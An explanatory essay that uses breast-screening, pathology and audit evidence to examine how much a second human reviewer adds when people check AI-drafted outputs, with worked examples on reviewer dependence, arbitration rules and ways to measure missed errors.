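# What evidence on double reading says about layered human review of AI outputs

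## What is double reading, and why compare it with human review of AI?

Double reading means that two people examine the same case, one after the other or in parallel, before anyone makes a decision. Hospitals and audit firms have worked this way for decades, and many organisations now review AI output in a similar way. At an insurer, for example, an AI system might draft the letters that accept or refuse claims. A claims handler, the first reader, checks each draft against the policy and the claimant's file. A team leader, the second reader, then reads the letter and signs it off before it is posted. This is a review chain, a sequence of reviewers, human or machine, that an output passes through before anyone uses it.

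The insurer pays a team leader to check the handler's work because the handler will sometimes miss an error. If the AI refuses a claim by citing an exclusion that isn't in the claimant's policy, and the handler lets it through, the insurer counts on the team leader to notice. How many errors she catches depends partly on how many the handler misses and how many of those she is able to see. But she can also fail to stop an error that she is able to see. She may know that the handler approved the letter and be swayed by his judgment. She may read it less carefully because someone has already checked it. Or she may spot the bad exclusion and object, but be overruled because the company gives the final say to the handler, who knows the file.

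All of these look the same from outside, as a wrong letter with two approvals, but they need different repairs. Hiding the handler's verdict won't stop a team leader from skimming, and making her personally answerable for the letter won't help if a rule overrides her. A simpler possibility is that the handler and team leader both read carefully but misunderstood the same badly worded clause. That is a shared miss, an error that both reviewers overlook, often because the same features make it hard for both to spot.

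### How three professions organise a second look

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Double reading of these X-rays has been standard in Scotland since screening began there in 1990 and is now widespread across the UK, according to the Royal College of Radiologists in *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. In England, two trained readers look at every woman's images, as PHE Screening explained in *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). The readers include radiologists, who are doctors specialising in medical images, as well as specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021).

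Each reader decides whether the woman should be recalled for further tests for suspected cancer or returned to routine screening, which in England means another invitation in three years. If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) described both arrangements without recommending one over the other. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall, to limit the total number of recalls.

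Arbitrators normally see only cases that at least one reader has flagged, so, as Public Health England points out, they can't find a cancer that both readers overlooked. They can cancel false alarms, but they can also cancel a true alarm by siding with the wrong reader. In the Dutch region that Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's answers, and a recall by either one was enough to bring the woman back. This arrangement kept arbitrators from overturning correct recalls, but it also left both readers' false alarms in place. In the United States a single reader is the norm, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) note in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

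Double reading is less uniform in pathology. A pathologist examines a patient's tissue or cells, usually on glass slides under a microscope, and writes the diagnosis that treatment depends on. One pathologist's reading is enough for most diagnoses, and the laboratory adds a second opinion in some cases. In their guidance for UK pathologists, *Quality assurance in histopathology and cytopathology reporting practice*, Helliwell and Allen (2009) warned that "double reporting" could mean anything from a quick look at the slides, just to confirm the broad category, to a full review of every slide alongside the patient's scans. The reviewer might or might not know the first diagnosis. Helliwell and Allen recommended double reporting for a few difficult diagnoses, including melanoma, and left other cases to local protocols.

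American practice is similar. The College of American Pathologists, in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015), let each laboratory's director decide how much to review. Some departments reviewed up to 10% of their cases, and a department could choose them at random or by type (every first breast biopsy, for example). In its updated guideline, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), the College asks laboratories to write down their procedures and complete the review before the diagnosis becomes final. Ideally, the reviewer is independent and at least as expert as the first pathologist. Neither country has a standing arbitrator for disagreements. A third pathologist may give an opinion, and in the UK guidance the person who signs the report is responsible for its contents.

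Auditing, the outside examination of a company's accounts, has the longest chain of review of the three. Typically a junior member of the audit team, the preparer, tests part of the accounts and writes up the work, and a manager reviews the write-up. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, supervises them both and is responsible for the conclusion. Then, in an engagement quality review, a partner from outside the audit team checks the audit's main judgments before the firm issues its report.

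*AS 1220*, a standard set by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires this last review for every audit done under the board's standards. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and the team, reads their documentation, and may approve the report only if he or she is not aware of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The firm may not let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it. To keep some distance from the audit, the reviewer may not make decisions for the team and, except at certain exempt firms, may not have led either of the two previous audits of the same company.

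The reviewing partner does not audit the company again. *Engagement Quality Reviews* (2022), a standard from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) for companies outside the PCAOB's reach, requires the reviewer to read selected documents but not to gather any evidence. This differs from breast screening, where the second reader looks at the same mammogram as the first. A reviewing partner looks mostly at what the first readers wrote about the accounts, and so can easily miss a fact that never reached the file. The insurer's team leader could be in either position, depending on whether she opens the claimant's file or only reads the letter.

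### The choices that set these systems apart

A blinded second reader cannot see the first reader's answer. Coolen and colleagues, following Dutch usage, call unblinded reading "independent", although most people would guess that the word meant nearly the opposite. In English breast screening, blinding is a software setting that the first reader chooses and the second can change. The screen shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion when blinding is on. Of the 43 centres that Cooper and colleagues analysed, 23 worked unblinded, 14 worked blinded and 6 had a mixture. At the service in north-east Scotland that de Vries and colleagues examined, the second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first opinion, and the arbitrator saw both opinions.

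Whether two readers work in parallel or in sequence also matters. If the second reader in a sequence can't see the first reader's findings, they have much the same information as they would in parallel, though they may still know that someone has already read the case. Audit review can't be parallel or blinded in this way, because the reviewing partner has to see the team's work to review it.

An organisation must then decide whether the second reader sees every case or a selection, and who settles a disagreement. Here is how the fields have chosen:

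| Field | Can the second reader see the first answer? | Parallel or in sequence? | Which cases? | Who settles disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, England | Depends on the centre | In sequence | Every case | A third reader or a group |
| Breast screening, southern Netherlands (2013–15) | No | In effect parallel | Every case | Nobody; one recall is enough |
| Pathology, UK and US | Depends on the laboratory | Usually in sequence | A selection | Local practice, sometimes a third pathologist |
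| Company audits, US (PCAOB rules) | Yes | In sequence | Every audit, but only its main judgments | The report waits until the reviewer approves |

In the audit row, "every audit" means that the reviewer checks each audit but reads only part of its file. An organisation that says two people review all of its AI output could mean that the second person reads each output in full, or only part of each one.

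### Measuring whether readers get it right

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that a reader leaves unflagged. Estimates for single reading in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) illustrate both measures, although they come from three studies of film mammograms, a technique most European programmes have since replaced. Out of 1,000 women, 7 have cancer. A reader with 75% sensitivity recalls about 5 of the 7. If the same reader has 95% specificity, they correctly clear about 943 of the 993 women who have no cancer and recall the other 50 or so.

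Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real problems. In this example it is 5 out of 55, or about 9%, even though the reader is right about 95% of healthy women. The value is low because cancer is rare in a screened population, not because the reader is careless. When so few women have cancer, even a small rate of false alarms among the healthy produces more false alarms than true ones. Anyone looking for rare mistakes in AI drafts faces the same problem, so a team leader whose objections usually turn out to be unfounded may still be doing her job well.

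Calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many problems nobody flagged. Screening programmes can estimate this number in an unusual way, by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after a screen that was read as normal. In the Dutch region, screening found 704 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 162 before the next round two years later. Dividing 704 by the total of 866 gives a sensitivity of 81% for the programme as a whole.

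The method is rough because some interval cancers were probably too small to see on the original image, or not there yet, and the count grows with longer follow-up. The three film studies behind the European estimates followed women for one, two and three years respectively, so comparing sensitivities across programmes calls for caution.

### Influence and effort

Anchoring means being drawn towards an answer one has already seen. For example, a second radiologist who knows that a colleague wanted a recall may find an ambiguous shadow more suspicious than she would have on her own. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer with too little checking, as when the claims handler approves a refusal without opening the policy because the last fifty drafts were fine. The two can overlap when the first answer comes from a machine, but anchoring can affect even a reader who examines the case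 carefully.

When responsibility is diffused, each person feels less responsible for a result because others are responsible for it too. If two people sign the insurer's letter, each might feel that a mistake would be mostly the other's fault. Social loafing is the behaviour of putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. A team leader who would check every figure in her own letter might check only two or three in a letter that the handler has already checked.

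The feeling may well lead someone to cut corners, but it need not, and people can cut corners for other reasons, most obviously a long queue. Effort is also hard to judge from ordinary records. Coolen and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure their radiologists would have read the same way without a second reader to back them up.

### Why these fields are worth studying

One reason for the comparison is that double reading has been studied on a large scale. Cooper and colleagues had records for 1,119,191 women, among whom screening found 9,656 cancers. Because that is fewer than one cancer per hundred women, detecting a modest difference between two ways of reading takes a sample this large. English centres also differ in whether they blind the second reader, so researchers can compare the two arrangements in everyday work, although the centres may also differ in other ways.

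The other reason is that in screening, the correct answer often becomes known. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman had cancer, and interval cancers reveal at least some of the misses. Pathology and auditing provide weaker evidence about errors. When two pathologists disagree, the second is not always right, as the College of American Pathologists cautioned in 2015, so the number of disagreements can't be taken as the number of errors. In auditing, government-mandated inspectors re-examine finished audits and record what the reviewing partner missed, but PCAOB staff warn in *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) that the audits they select are not necessarily a representative sample.

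A mammogram reader looks for one disease in one kind of image, but AI-written text, code and decisions can be wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand, and often nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. The second mammogram reader also reads after a trained colleague, while the insurer's handler starts from a machine's finished draft, which may read just as smoothly when it is wrong.

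## How much can a second reviewer add?

Suppose the insurer's AI system drafts 1,000 letters, and 50 of them contain an error that should stop them from going out. The claims handler misses 20% of the errors and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound letters. He catches 40 errors, lets 10 through and raises about 48 false alarms among the 950 sound letters. The team leader reads the same 1,000 letters with the same error rates. If her misses are independent of his, she misses 20% of the 10 errors that got past him, and 2 wrong letters reach claimants.

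So the team leader stops 8 errors that the handler missed. She would catch 40 working alone, but he has already found 32 of those. Even when everything goes well, a second reader adds less than the first because fewer errors are left to find.

These rates are only illustrative, and the step from 10 errors to 2 needs caution because it assumes independence, meaning that the team leader is no more likely to miss an error that the handler missed than any other error. If that assumption is wrong, she catches fewer of those 10 errors than calculated, and in the worst case none of them.

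### When the second reader tends to miss the same errors

Nuclear engineers have had to put numbers on this problem. In human reliability analysis, they estimate how likely plant operators are to make a mistake and how likely a colleague checking the work is to miss it. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). They defined five levels of dependence between one task and the next, whether the same person does both or two people do one each.

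Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the formulas, and the table applies them to the insurer's 1,000 letters. N is the second reader's ordinary chance of missing an error, here 20%.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reader misses what the first missed | In the example | Errors that pass both readers |
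|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 3.1 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Under high dependence, the team leader is certain to repeat half of the handler's 10 misses. She has her ordinary chance of catching the other 5 and misses 1 of them, so she repeats 6 in total. The share she is certain to repeat falls to a seventh under moderate dependence and a twentieth under low dependence.

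Low dependence has little effect here only because these readers miss so many errors. If each reader missed just 1% of 10,000 errors, the first would miss 100, and an independent second reader would miss 1 of those. About 6 would get past both readers with low dependence, and about 50 with high dependence. The better the readers are, the more the second one's value depends on whether they both miss the same errors.

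The formulas are engineering conventions, not derived from measurements. In a 1980 draft of the handbook, available from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Swain and Guttmann called their settings "interim values" and said they had picked them to give believable answers. They had considered spacing the levels evenly, at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way to complete dependence, but even low dependence then made double failures far more common than independence did. They found that a logarithmic scale made double failures implausibly rare.

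Yang and Park, who have begun to test the formulas, say engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They took records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and estimated the dependence between pairs of actions by the same student. Their eight estimates range from 20% to 100%, on a scale where the handbook's "high" level is 50%. But each estimate rests on only one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students, and none of the pairs involved one person checking another. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for revising the numbers for a review chain.

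Choosing a level takes judgement too. Bell and Swain, in a companion guide from the NRC (1983), warned that there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for it. In their worked example of a reactor emergency, they rated dependence as high between two operators and low to moderate between an operator and the shift supervisor. With those ratings, the insurer would expect 6 errors to get past two claims handlers but only 2 or 3 to get past a handler and a team leader. Nobody has shown that claims staff behave like reactor operators, so the formulas are better for showing how much dependence could matter than for predicting what a particular pair of readers will miss.

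### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two readers can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that when fully independent teams write versions of the same program, the versions will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Some software engineers had hoped that such versions would rarely fail together.

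The same reasoning applies to the 50 wrong letters. Suppose 40 of the errors are easy and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 10 are hard and each reader misses 80%. Each reader then misses 10 errors, 2 easy and 8 hard. Even if both work carefully and without communicating, the team leader misses 80% of the 8 hard errors that the handler misses, or 6.4. Both also miss about 0.1 of an easy error. So 6.5 errors get through, more than three times the 2 expected from multiplying the readers' overall miss rates.

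In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if q is the chance that a reader misses a particular error, then:

chance that both readers miss = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if they are all equally hard. In the example, the sum is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is 6.5 of the 50 errors. A third reader of the same kind would still leave about 5. Hiding the earlier verdicts wouldn't help, because they didn't affect anyone's judgment.

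Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in different ways and so may find different inputs hard. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures whether the errors that are hard for one reader are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative. Suppose the 10 hard errors all misstate a legal rule, and the insurer sends the letters to a lawyer instead of the team leader. The lawyer misses only 5% of those 10 but, knowing less about claims, misses about 24% of the other 40. The lawyer still misses 20% overall, but only about 0.9 errors would get past both readers, fewer than if the two readers' misses were independent.

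In 2003 Lorenzo Strigini, Eugenio Alberdi and Andrey Povyakalo applied these models to software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader. In their analysis, the software's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many more cancers the reader will find with its help. Its accuracy on the cancers that the reader finds hard matters more, as does whether the reader becomes less watchful when the software marks nothing.

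Swain and Guttmann's draft also gives a more everyday example of a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures the same way twice, they assume high dependence between the two attempts. If he starts from the bottom the second time, they assume low dependence, although he may again misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day, his arithmetic should be practically independent of the first attempt, but he will probably misread any ambiguous instructions on the form in the same way.

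They also imagine that he takes his records to a tax firm. The firm can do its own arithmetic, but it can't tell if the records are wrong but believable. Likewise, if the team leader never opens the claimant's file, she depends completely on what the handler has told her and can't catch believable errors in it, however good she is.

### How one reader can weaken the other

Readers can also make each other less accurate. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which concerns nuclear operators, traces dependence between errors to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. On this account, it matters why the first person failed. If the handler understood the policy but typed the wrong clause number, the team leader has no special reason to overlook the error. If he misunderstood the exclusion and attached a note explaining why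 it applies, she may adopt his misunderstanding.

Whaley and Kelly argue that new information is the best remedy, if it is enough to change the person's mind. A different crew or a long gap may not be sufficient, because people in one organisation can share the same assumptions. They base this on research into memory and decision-making, not on counts of missed errors. A newer NRC dependence model (2021) similarly starts from how one person's failure changes the circumstances in which the next person acts. Breast screening provides some direct evidence of influence. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers who could see a first reader's recall decision were somewhat more likely to agree with it.

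Reduced effort can have a similar effect. A team leader may skim the letters the handler passed and read closely the ones he questioned, so she pays the least attention to the letters where he missed something. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a UK nuclear operator where two-person checks had become a habit and staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors. People checking a superior's work might also keep their doubts to themselves. Watson and Sides don't report how many errors the checks missed, and they found little evidence from any industry that such checks work.

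Their point about superiors complicates the handbook's advice. Swain and Guttmann expected more dependence between people of similar status, training and responsibility, which would favour pairing people of different rank. That may work when the senior person reads second, but a junior second reader could be less likely to object because of the difference in rank.

The handler may also read less carefully because he knows that the team leader will read after him. Enough slackening would cancel the benefit of a second reader. One careful reader who misses 20% of the 50 errors lets 10 through. Two independent readers would let the same number through if each missed 45%, but under high dependence each would only have to miss about 31%. In that case, an insurer whose staff went from missing 20% to missing 31% because they were sharing the job would do as well with one careful reader, at half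 the cost. Experiments would have to show whether people slacken that much.

### Turning two answers into one decision

In the calculations so far, an objection from either reader stops a letter. The insurer could instead require both to object, or send disagreements to an arbitrator. The next table compares these rules, with results rounded to whole letters. The arbitrator has the same error rates as the other two readers and judges independently of them. The high-dependence columns apply the handbook's formula to false alarms as well as misses.

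| Rule | Missed errors, independent readers | False alarms, independent readers | Missed errors, high dependence | False alarms, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 10 | 48 | 10 | 48 |
| Either objects | 2 | 93 | 6 | 70 |
| Both must object | 18 | 2 | 14 | 25 |
| Arbitration | 5 | 7 | 8 | 27 |

With independent readers, the "either" rule catches 8 more errors than a single reader does, but it also raises 45 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does and how long it takes to clear a sound letter. Requiring both readers to object nearly eliminates false alarms, but it catches fewer errors than a single reader does. It misses 18, nearly twice as many.

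Under arbitration, a third reader sees the 106 disputed letters, 16 of which contain errors. The arbitrator upholds about 13 of the 16 correct objections and rejects 3. Neither of the first two readers noticed another 2 errors, so 5 are missed in total. When the first two readers' judgments are dependent, they agree more often, so the choice of rule affects fewer letters and the results of all the rules are more similar.

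The arbitration row probably overstates accuracy, since letters that two trained readers disagree about are likely to be difficult for a third. If the arbitrator tossed a coin, the result would be 10 missed errors and 48 false alarms, the same as for one reader alone. This is true at any level of dependence between the two readers, as long as they are equally good. Arbitration therefore improves on a single reader's accuracy only if arbitrators do better than chance on the letters the first two readers disagree about.

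English screening data show the same trade-offs. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 401,682 women in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. The women came from the same trial as Cooper and colleagues' data, and the analysis included only cases in which the second reader was blinded. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 women, and both wanted to recall 12,667. After arbitration, the centres recalled 15,979.

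By the end of the next screening round, 3,931 of the women whom at least one reader had flagged had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3,251 of those whom both had flagged. The centres found 3,539 cancers at the original screen. Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flagged, arbitration spared about 11,000 women a recall, and at most about 390 women whom a reader had flagged were diagnosed later. Arbitration delayed fewer than 390 diagnoses, because some of those women were recalled for tests that found nothing, and some may have developed a cancer that had little to do with what the reader saw.

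If the insurer gives the handler the final say, the errors the team leader catches are corrected only when the handler changes his mind. If he never does, 10 wrong letters go out, the same number as if she had not read them.

### Measuring what a second reader adds

The number of objections the team leader raises is a poor measure of her value, because it counts false alarms along with real errors and leaves out everything she missed. The insurer can measure her value directly by putting letters with known mistakes into the ordinary flow, recording who notices the mistakes, and removing the letters before anyone posts them.

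Yang and Park's method for estimating dependence from counts of failures suits this kind of test. If J is the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader also misses, then:

dependence = (J − N)/(1 − N)

Suppose the insurer plants 200 errors. The handler misses 40 of them, and the team leader misses 16 of those 40, so J is 40%. If her ordinary miss rate N is 20%, dependence is 25%, between the handbook's moderate and high levels. At that level, both readers would miss 4 of the original 50 errors.

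The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 40 misses. The margin of error puts J between about 25% and 55%, and dependence between 6% and 44%. The insurer also needs a value for N, which it can get by planting errors in letters and giving them to the team leader before anyone else has read them. Yang and Park could not measure N in their own data, so they used a standard value.

Planted errors can also help separate the causes of dependence. The insurer could take the letters that the handler wrongly approved, mix them with others, and give them to several team leaders. Some would see the handler's verdict, some would not, and others would know that nobody else was checking. If hiding the verdict raises the catch rate, influence was part of the problem. If the catch rate rises when team leaders know they are the only reader, reduced effort was too. Errors that careful readers working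 alone still miss are probably just hard to spot. This test depends on planting realistic mistakes, because crude ones are too easy to catch. Real errors found after earlier letters went out are a useful source, though they may be harder than average to spot because they have already been missed once.

Blinded re-review avoids the problem of realism. A fresh reader reviews a random sample of finished letters without knowing the earlier verdicts, and the insurer counts the errors the first two readers missed. But the remaining errors are rare. If the first two readers are independent, about 860 of the 1,000 letters pass both, and 2 of these contain an error. If they are highly dependent, about 890 pass and 6 contain an error. A sample of 100 would most likely turn up no errors in either case, so distinguishing independence from high dependence takes thousands of letters. The fresh reader may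 also find the same errors hard to spot, so they should have more time than the first two and access to the original documents.

The third method, the overlap or capture-recapture estimate, uses only the readers' ordinary results. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. In the same way, if the handler finds 40 errors and the team leader, blinded, finds 32 of those 40, she seems to catch 80% of errors. If she found 40 altogether, the total should be about 50. The number that both missed follows from three counts:

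missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

In the example this is 8 × 8 / 32, or 2, which is correct for independent readers. But the method assumes independence, which is in doubt. In the earlier case with 40 easy and 10 hard errors, the two readers would catch about 36.5 of the same errors, and each would catch another 3.5 alone. The formula would estimate that both missed 0.3 errors, when the real number is 6.5. Readers who share a blind spot agree more often, which makes the formula underestimate how many errors both missed.

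The formula can be tried on the English screening records. Among the women whose second reader was blinded, Cooper and colleagues report 3,066 cancers found by the first reader, 3,226 by the second and 3,355 in total after arbitration. So both readers found 2,937, the first alone found 129 and the second alone found 289. The formula gives 129 × 289 / 2,937, an estimate of only about 13 cancers missed by both.

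Over the next three years, doctors diagnosed 768 interval cancers in the same group, 724 of them in women whom the centres had not recalled. Comparing the 724 with the estimate of 13 is not quite fair, partly because some of the 724 could not have been seen at screening. Others may be cancers that one reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed. Those would count as interval cancers but be missing from that reader's total, which would make the estimate of 13 too low.

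Quinn and colleagues' figures avoid the problem with arbitration because they record what each reader decided before it. They come largely from the same women, so they improve the calculation but don't independently confirm it. Of the women diagnosed with cancer by the next screening round, the first reader alone decided to recall 262, the second alone 418, and both 3,251. The formula predicts that both readers missed about 34 cancers, but neither reader had flagged 2,925 of the women with a diagnosis. Most of these cancers were found only at the next routine screen, and many had probably grown in the meantime.

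Interval cancers alone are a stricter test of the estimate of 34. At most about 390 of the 813 interval cancers were in women whom either reader had flagged, so both readers passed at least 420. For the estimate to be right, no more than about 8% of those 420 could have been visible at screening. If the share was higher, the two readers missed more of the same cancers than they would have if their errors were independent, even though neither could see the other's answer.

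An organisation that reviews AI output could make the same comparison if it records each reviewer's verdict separately and tracks later outcomes. For the insurer, successful appeals could serve as the equivalent of interval cancers, although wrong refusals that claimants don't appeal would go unrecorded.

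## How many more cancers does a second reader of mammograms find?

In the Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied, second readers added 82 cancers to the 616 that first readers had found. Thirteen radiologists shared the 99,013 mammograms, and each of them read at least 10,000 a year. The first readers recalled 2,928 women. The second readers, who couldn't see those decisions, recalled another 612. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, a gain of 13%, and the recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. False alarms went up from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. (The paper's abstract gives 24.4 for the first readers, but its count of 2,312 false alarms works out at 23.4.)

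There were about 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with 4.8 recalls for each cancer that the first readers found. About 69% of the extra women recalled had further imaging but no biopsy. The European Commission's guideline panel put the average reading time at 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram. At that speed, the second readers spent between 11 and 16 hours reading for each extra cancer they found.

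The radiographer who took the images noted whether she would recall the woman, and both radiologists could see her note. If it swayed them in the same direction, the second reader added less than a fully independent one would have.

England's results look better still. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 centres, covering 805,206 women. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them. After a second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, or 5,432 fewer women. Yet they found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged.

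### Why arbitration can lower recalls

Under the Dutch rule, a second reader could only add recalls, and the same rule would have raised England's recall rate to 6.19%. With arbitration, if the second reader sees nothing wrong, the arbitrators can cancel the first reader's false alarm. Recalls fall below the first reader's level if the arbitrators uphold fewer disputed recalls than the number that only the first reader wanted.

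English arbitrators met that condition easily. In the data that Quinn and colleagues analysed, the first reader alone wanted to recall 7,896 women and the second reader alone another 6,366. Assuming the centres recalled every woman whom both readers flagged, the arbitrators upheld only about 3,300 of those 14,262 disputed recalls.

They could be this strict without missing many cancers because readers agree about cancers far more often than about false alarms. By the end of the next screening round, 26% of the women flagged by both readers had been diagnosed with cancer, compared with 5% of those flagged by only one.

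Other programmes have settled disagreements without lowering recalls. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) found a slightly higher recall rate with double reading at a Barcelona hospital, even though the radiologists there settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) studied film mammograms from the southern Netherlands, where the two radiologists discussed each disagreement and recalled the woman if either still thought it necessary. These discussions cancelled 25 recalls and missed one cancer, compared with recalling every woman whom either reader had flagged.

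| Study | Mammograms | Cancers found, first reader → both | Recall rate, first reader → both | Rule for disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen and colleagues | 99,013 | 616 → 698 (+13%) | 3.0% → 3.6% | Either reader's recall is enough |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | 805,206 | 6,428 → 7,055 (+10%) | 4.8% → 4.1% | Arbitration |
| Posso and colleagues | 28,636 | 137 → 148 (+8%) | 4.6% → 4.8% | Consensus or arbitration |
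| Duijm and colleagues | 106,093 | 492 → 529 (+8%) | 1.2% → 1.4% | Discussion, then recall if either reader still wants it |

The European Commission pooled four studies of double reading with consensus or arbitration and estimated that it leads to 8% more recalls than single reading (margin of error from 1% fewer to 18% more). England's drop in recalls therefore seems to depend on how strict its arbitrators are, and strictness varies even within one centre. In *Arbitration of round masses*, Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013) gave the same 36 cases to six pairs of arbitrators. One pair recalled 39% of the women and another recalled 81%, and all six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases. Every case involved a round mass, so arbitrators may agree more often about other kinds of abnormality.

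Strict arbitrators will dismiss some real cancers. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway, where the two radiologists discuss every woman either has flagged and consult a third if they can't agree. The radiologists dismissed 30,242 women, about nine-tenths of them flagged by only one reader. Doctors later diagnosed interval cancers in 117 of these women and found cancer in another 277 at the next screening.

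Not all of these were mistakes, since about 50 interval cancers would be expected among the same number of women whom neither reader had flagged. Even if all 394 cancers had been detectable at the time, recalling every woman the radiologists dismissed would have meant about 77 recalls per cancer, ten times as many as each extra cancer required in the Dutch series.

### What the Spanish studies could detect

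Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective. Among the 28,636 women in their study, double reading found 148 cancers and the first reader alone found 137, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 11 extra cancers is a gain of 8%, close to England's 10%, and the study was too small to confirm a gain of that size. Their test treated the two detection rates as if they came from separate groups of women. With about 140 cancers in each group, such a test has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the gain is more than a third, which is far larger than the gain in either of the large studies.

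Posso and colleagues did find a significant difference in sensitivity, which was 94.8% with double reading and 87.8% with single reading. This difference comes from the same 11 cancers, but sensitivity is calculated only among women with cancer, so the thousands of healthy women don't dilute it.

Another Spanish study by Posso's group, which Coolen and colleagues discuss, found a similar gain, from 4.2 to 4.6 cancers per 1,000. Posso also led a review that pooled four studies with 77,507 mammograms. Double reading detected 6.01 cancers per 1,000 and single reading 5.65, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms*. The reviewers called the evidence of benefit scarce, although their estimate was a gain of about 6%. The European Commission used seven studies with 593,318 mammograms and estimated a gain of 8%, with a margin of error from 3% to 14%. A second reader probably finds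 more cancers, and the likely gain is around a tenth.

In Barcelona, double reading cost €183,523 more than single reading, or €16,684 for each extra cancer found. That is about twice the average cost of a cancer found by single reading, €8,287. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 11 extra cancers. With 7, the cost of each would have been about €26,000, and with 15, about €12,000.

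Coolen and colleagues doubted that dropping the second reader would save much in the Netherlands, where a screening examination cost €66 and less than a tenth of that paid for radiologists. If both readers cost the same, the second reading cost less than €4,000 per extra cancer found, not counting the additional recalls.

### Which cancers the second reader adds

The extra cancers tend to be less advanced. In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader flagged were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The second reader's invasive cancers were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across rather than 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. About 32% were of the lowest grade, compared with 25% of the first reader's, as Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*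 Low-grade cancers look more like normal tissue and usually grow more slowly. The gap in grade was wider in the Dutch series, at 59% against 40%.

Coolen and colleagues note that finding a cancer while it is small may spare a woman harsher treatment later or save her life, but that it may also be overdiagnosis, where the cancer would never have troubled her and treatment only harms her. In their study, women whose cancer was found only by the second reader did not get noticeably lighter surgery. Of these 82 women, 20 had a mastectomy, a slightly larger share than among the first readers' cases, though the difference could easily be chance.

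The English figures make it unlikely that the extra cancers are mostly harmless, since nearly half were invasive and of intermediate or high grade. The dismissed women in Norway give some indication of what happens when a cancer that a reader may have spotted goes untreated. The 117 interval cancers among them had a median size of 20 mm, and 42% of those with a known lymph node result had spread to the nodes. The 277 cancers found at the next screening were much less advanced and resembled those in women whom nobody had flagged before, so the delay may have mattered little for these women. This kind of follow-up can't count the overdiagnosed cancers, though, because a cancer found at the next screening might also never have caused symptoms.

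Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, should be a better guide to whether the extra detection helps. If the additional cancers a second reader finds were harmless, finding them would not reduce the number of interval cancers. The European Commission estimated that double reading leads to 48 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms, which looks like good evidence that the extra detection helps.

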